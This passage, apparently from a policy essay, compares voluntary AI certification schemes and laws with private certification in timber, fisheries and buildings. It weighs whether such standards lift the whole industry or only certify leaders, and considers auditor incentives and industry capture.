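| Illinois law | Apparently, if the developer is subject to the law | Yes |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Only if the developer seeks certification for them | Only if the developer seeks certification for them |
| White House accord | Yes, but nobody can enforce it | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |

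The end of the Moratorium suggests that companies may leave a voluntary pact like the accord once staying becomes expensive. The AI companies also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which could raise the same antitrust questions the soy traders faced.

### A higher floor or a niche?

Several writers have asked what AI can learn from certified timber and food. Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Governing AI through ethical standards*. They describe three ways companies and campaigns use private standards: to fend off government rules, to push governments towards particular rules, or to show governments what is possible. They think AI standards are mostly used to push governments towards particular rules, but that a scandal or growing demand for regulation could change this.

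The White House accord could fit either of the first two descriptions. Its signatories accept that laws might make sense later, yet the government adopted it amid calls for binding rules. Auld and colleagues' framework mainly concerns this relationship between companies and governments, so it doesn't show whether certification reduces harm. Two of them also worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which was developing its own certification programme. In a later paper, *Design-by-Analogy*, Faveri and Auld (2024) ask what AI certification could learn from schemes in the environment, farming and banking. They note that such schemes often punish repeated violations by suspending certificates or expelling members, a penalty that did little to stop Indofood's palm oil business.

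Some evidence suggests that a standard can improve producers who never get certified. The National Research Council's *The Landscape of Certification Schemes* (2010), a report on an American workshop, describes builders who followed parts of LEED, a standard for green buildings, without paying for the certificate. The report calls this sort of evidence anecdotal. Such copying should be easier in AI, where a company can reuse a competitor's published method.

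Advocates of AI certification expect competition to help too. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, predicts a "race to the top" in which safer companies win customers. Crum argues that AI companies need regulation to earn their customers' trust. *Market Development*, from the US agency NTIA, cites LEED and the ENERGY STAR label as possible models.

Some participants at the same workshop took the opposite view, that certification created a "parallel universe" in which the best producers kept improving while the worst carried on as before. At the time, 84% of the FSC's coverage was in the United States and Europe, and much less was in tropical forests. Similarly, 89% of certified fish exports contained Alaskan salmon or New Zealand hoki. We would expect this if producers who already met the standard, or nearly met it, were the first to apply.

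Which outcome happens may depend on whether buyers themselves benefit from the certified standard. Almost all electrical appliances sold in America carry a safety label from Underwriters Laboratory, and the report points out that a buyer who chooses an unsafe appliance suffers the harm personally. Someone who buys uncertified timber does not suffer the harm it causes. ENERGY STAR fits this explanation, since an efficient fridge cuts its owner's electricity bill. If it holds for AI, market demand should lead most providers to adopt safeguards that protect customers' data, but only a few to adopt safeguards that protect strangers from cyberattacks, unless a law requires them.

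This also weakens Mueller and Yoo's argument in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2026) that private standards are the best practical way to govern AI. They base it partly on the success of standards in earlier digital technologies. But companies have their own reason to follow a networking standard, because without it their products won't connect to anything, whereas they may lose nothing by ignoring a standard on misuse.

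A certificate can also be too easy to get. *AI Certification* (2021) warns that certificates can fail to reflect what people actually do, and gives the example of a two-day executive course too short to teach much. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns of a race to the bottom that lets poor certificates spread. Illinois tries to prevent this by banning financial ties between developers and auditors and forbidding payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient.

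Stricter certifiers face competition from easier ones. Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) proposes an AI label based on principles from sustainability certification, and sees a dilemma in whether to include companies, which could capture the scheme if included or start their own if excluded. Forestry already has an industry label, the American Forest and Paper Association's Sustainable Forestry Initiative, so a company that dislikes the FSC's rules can get a different certificate.
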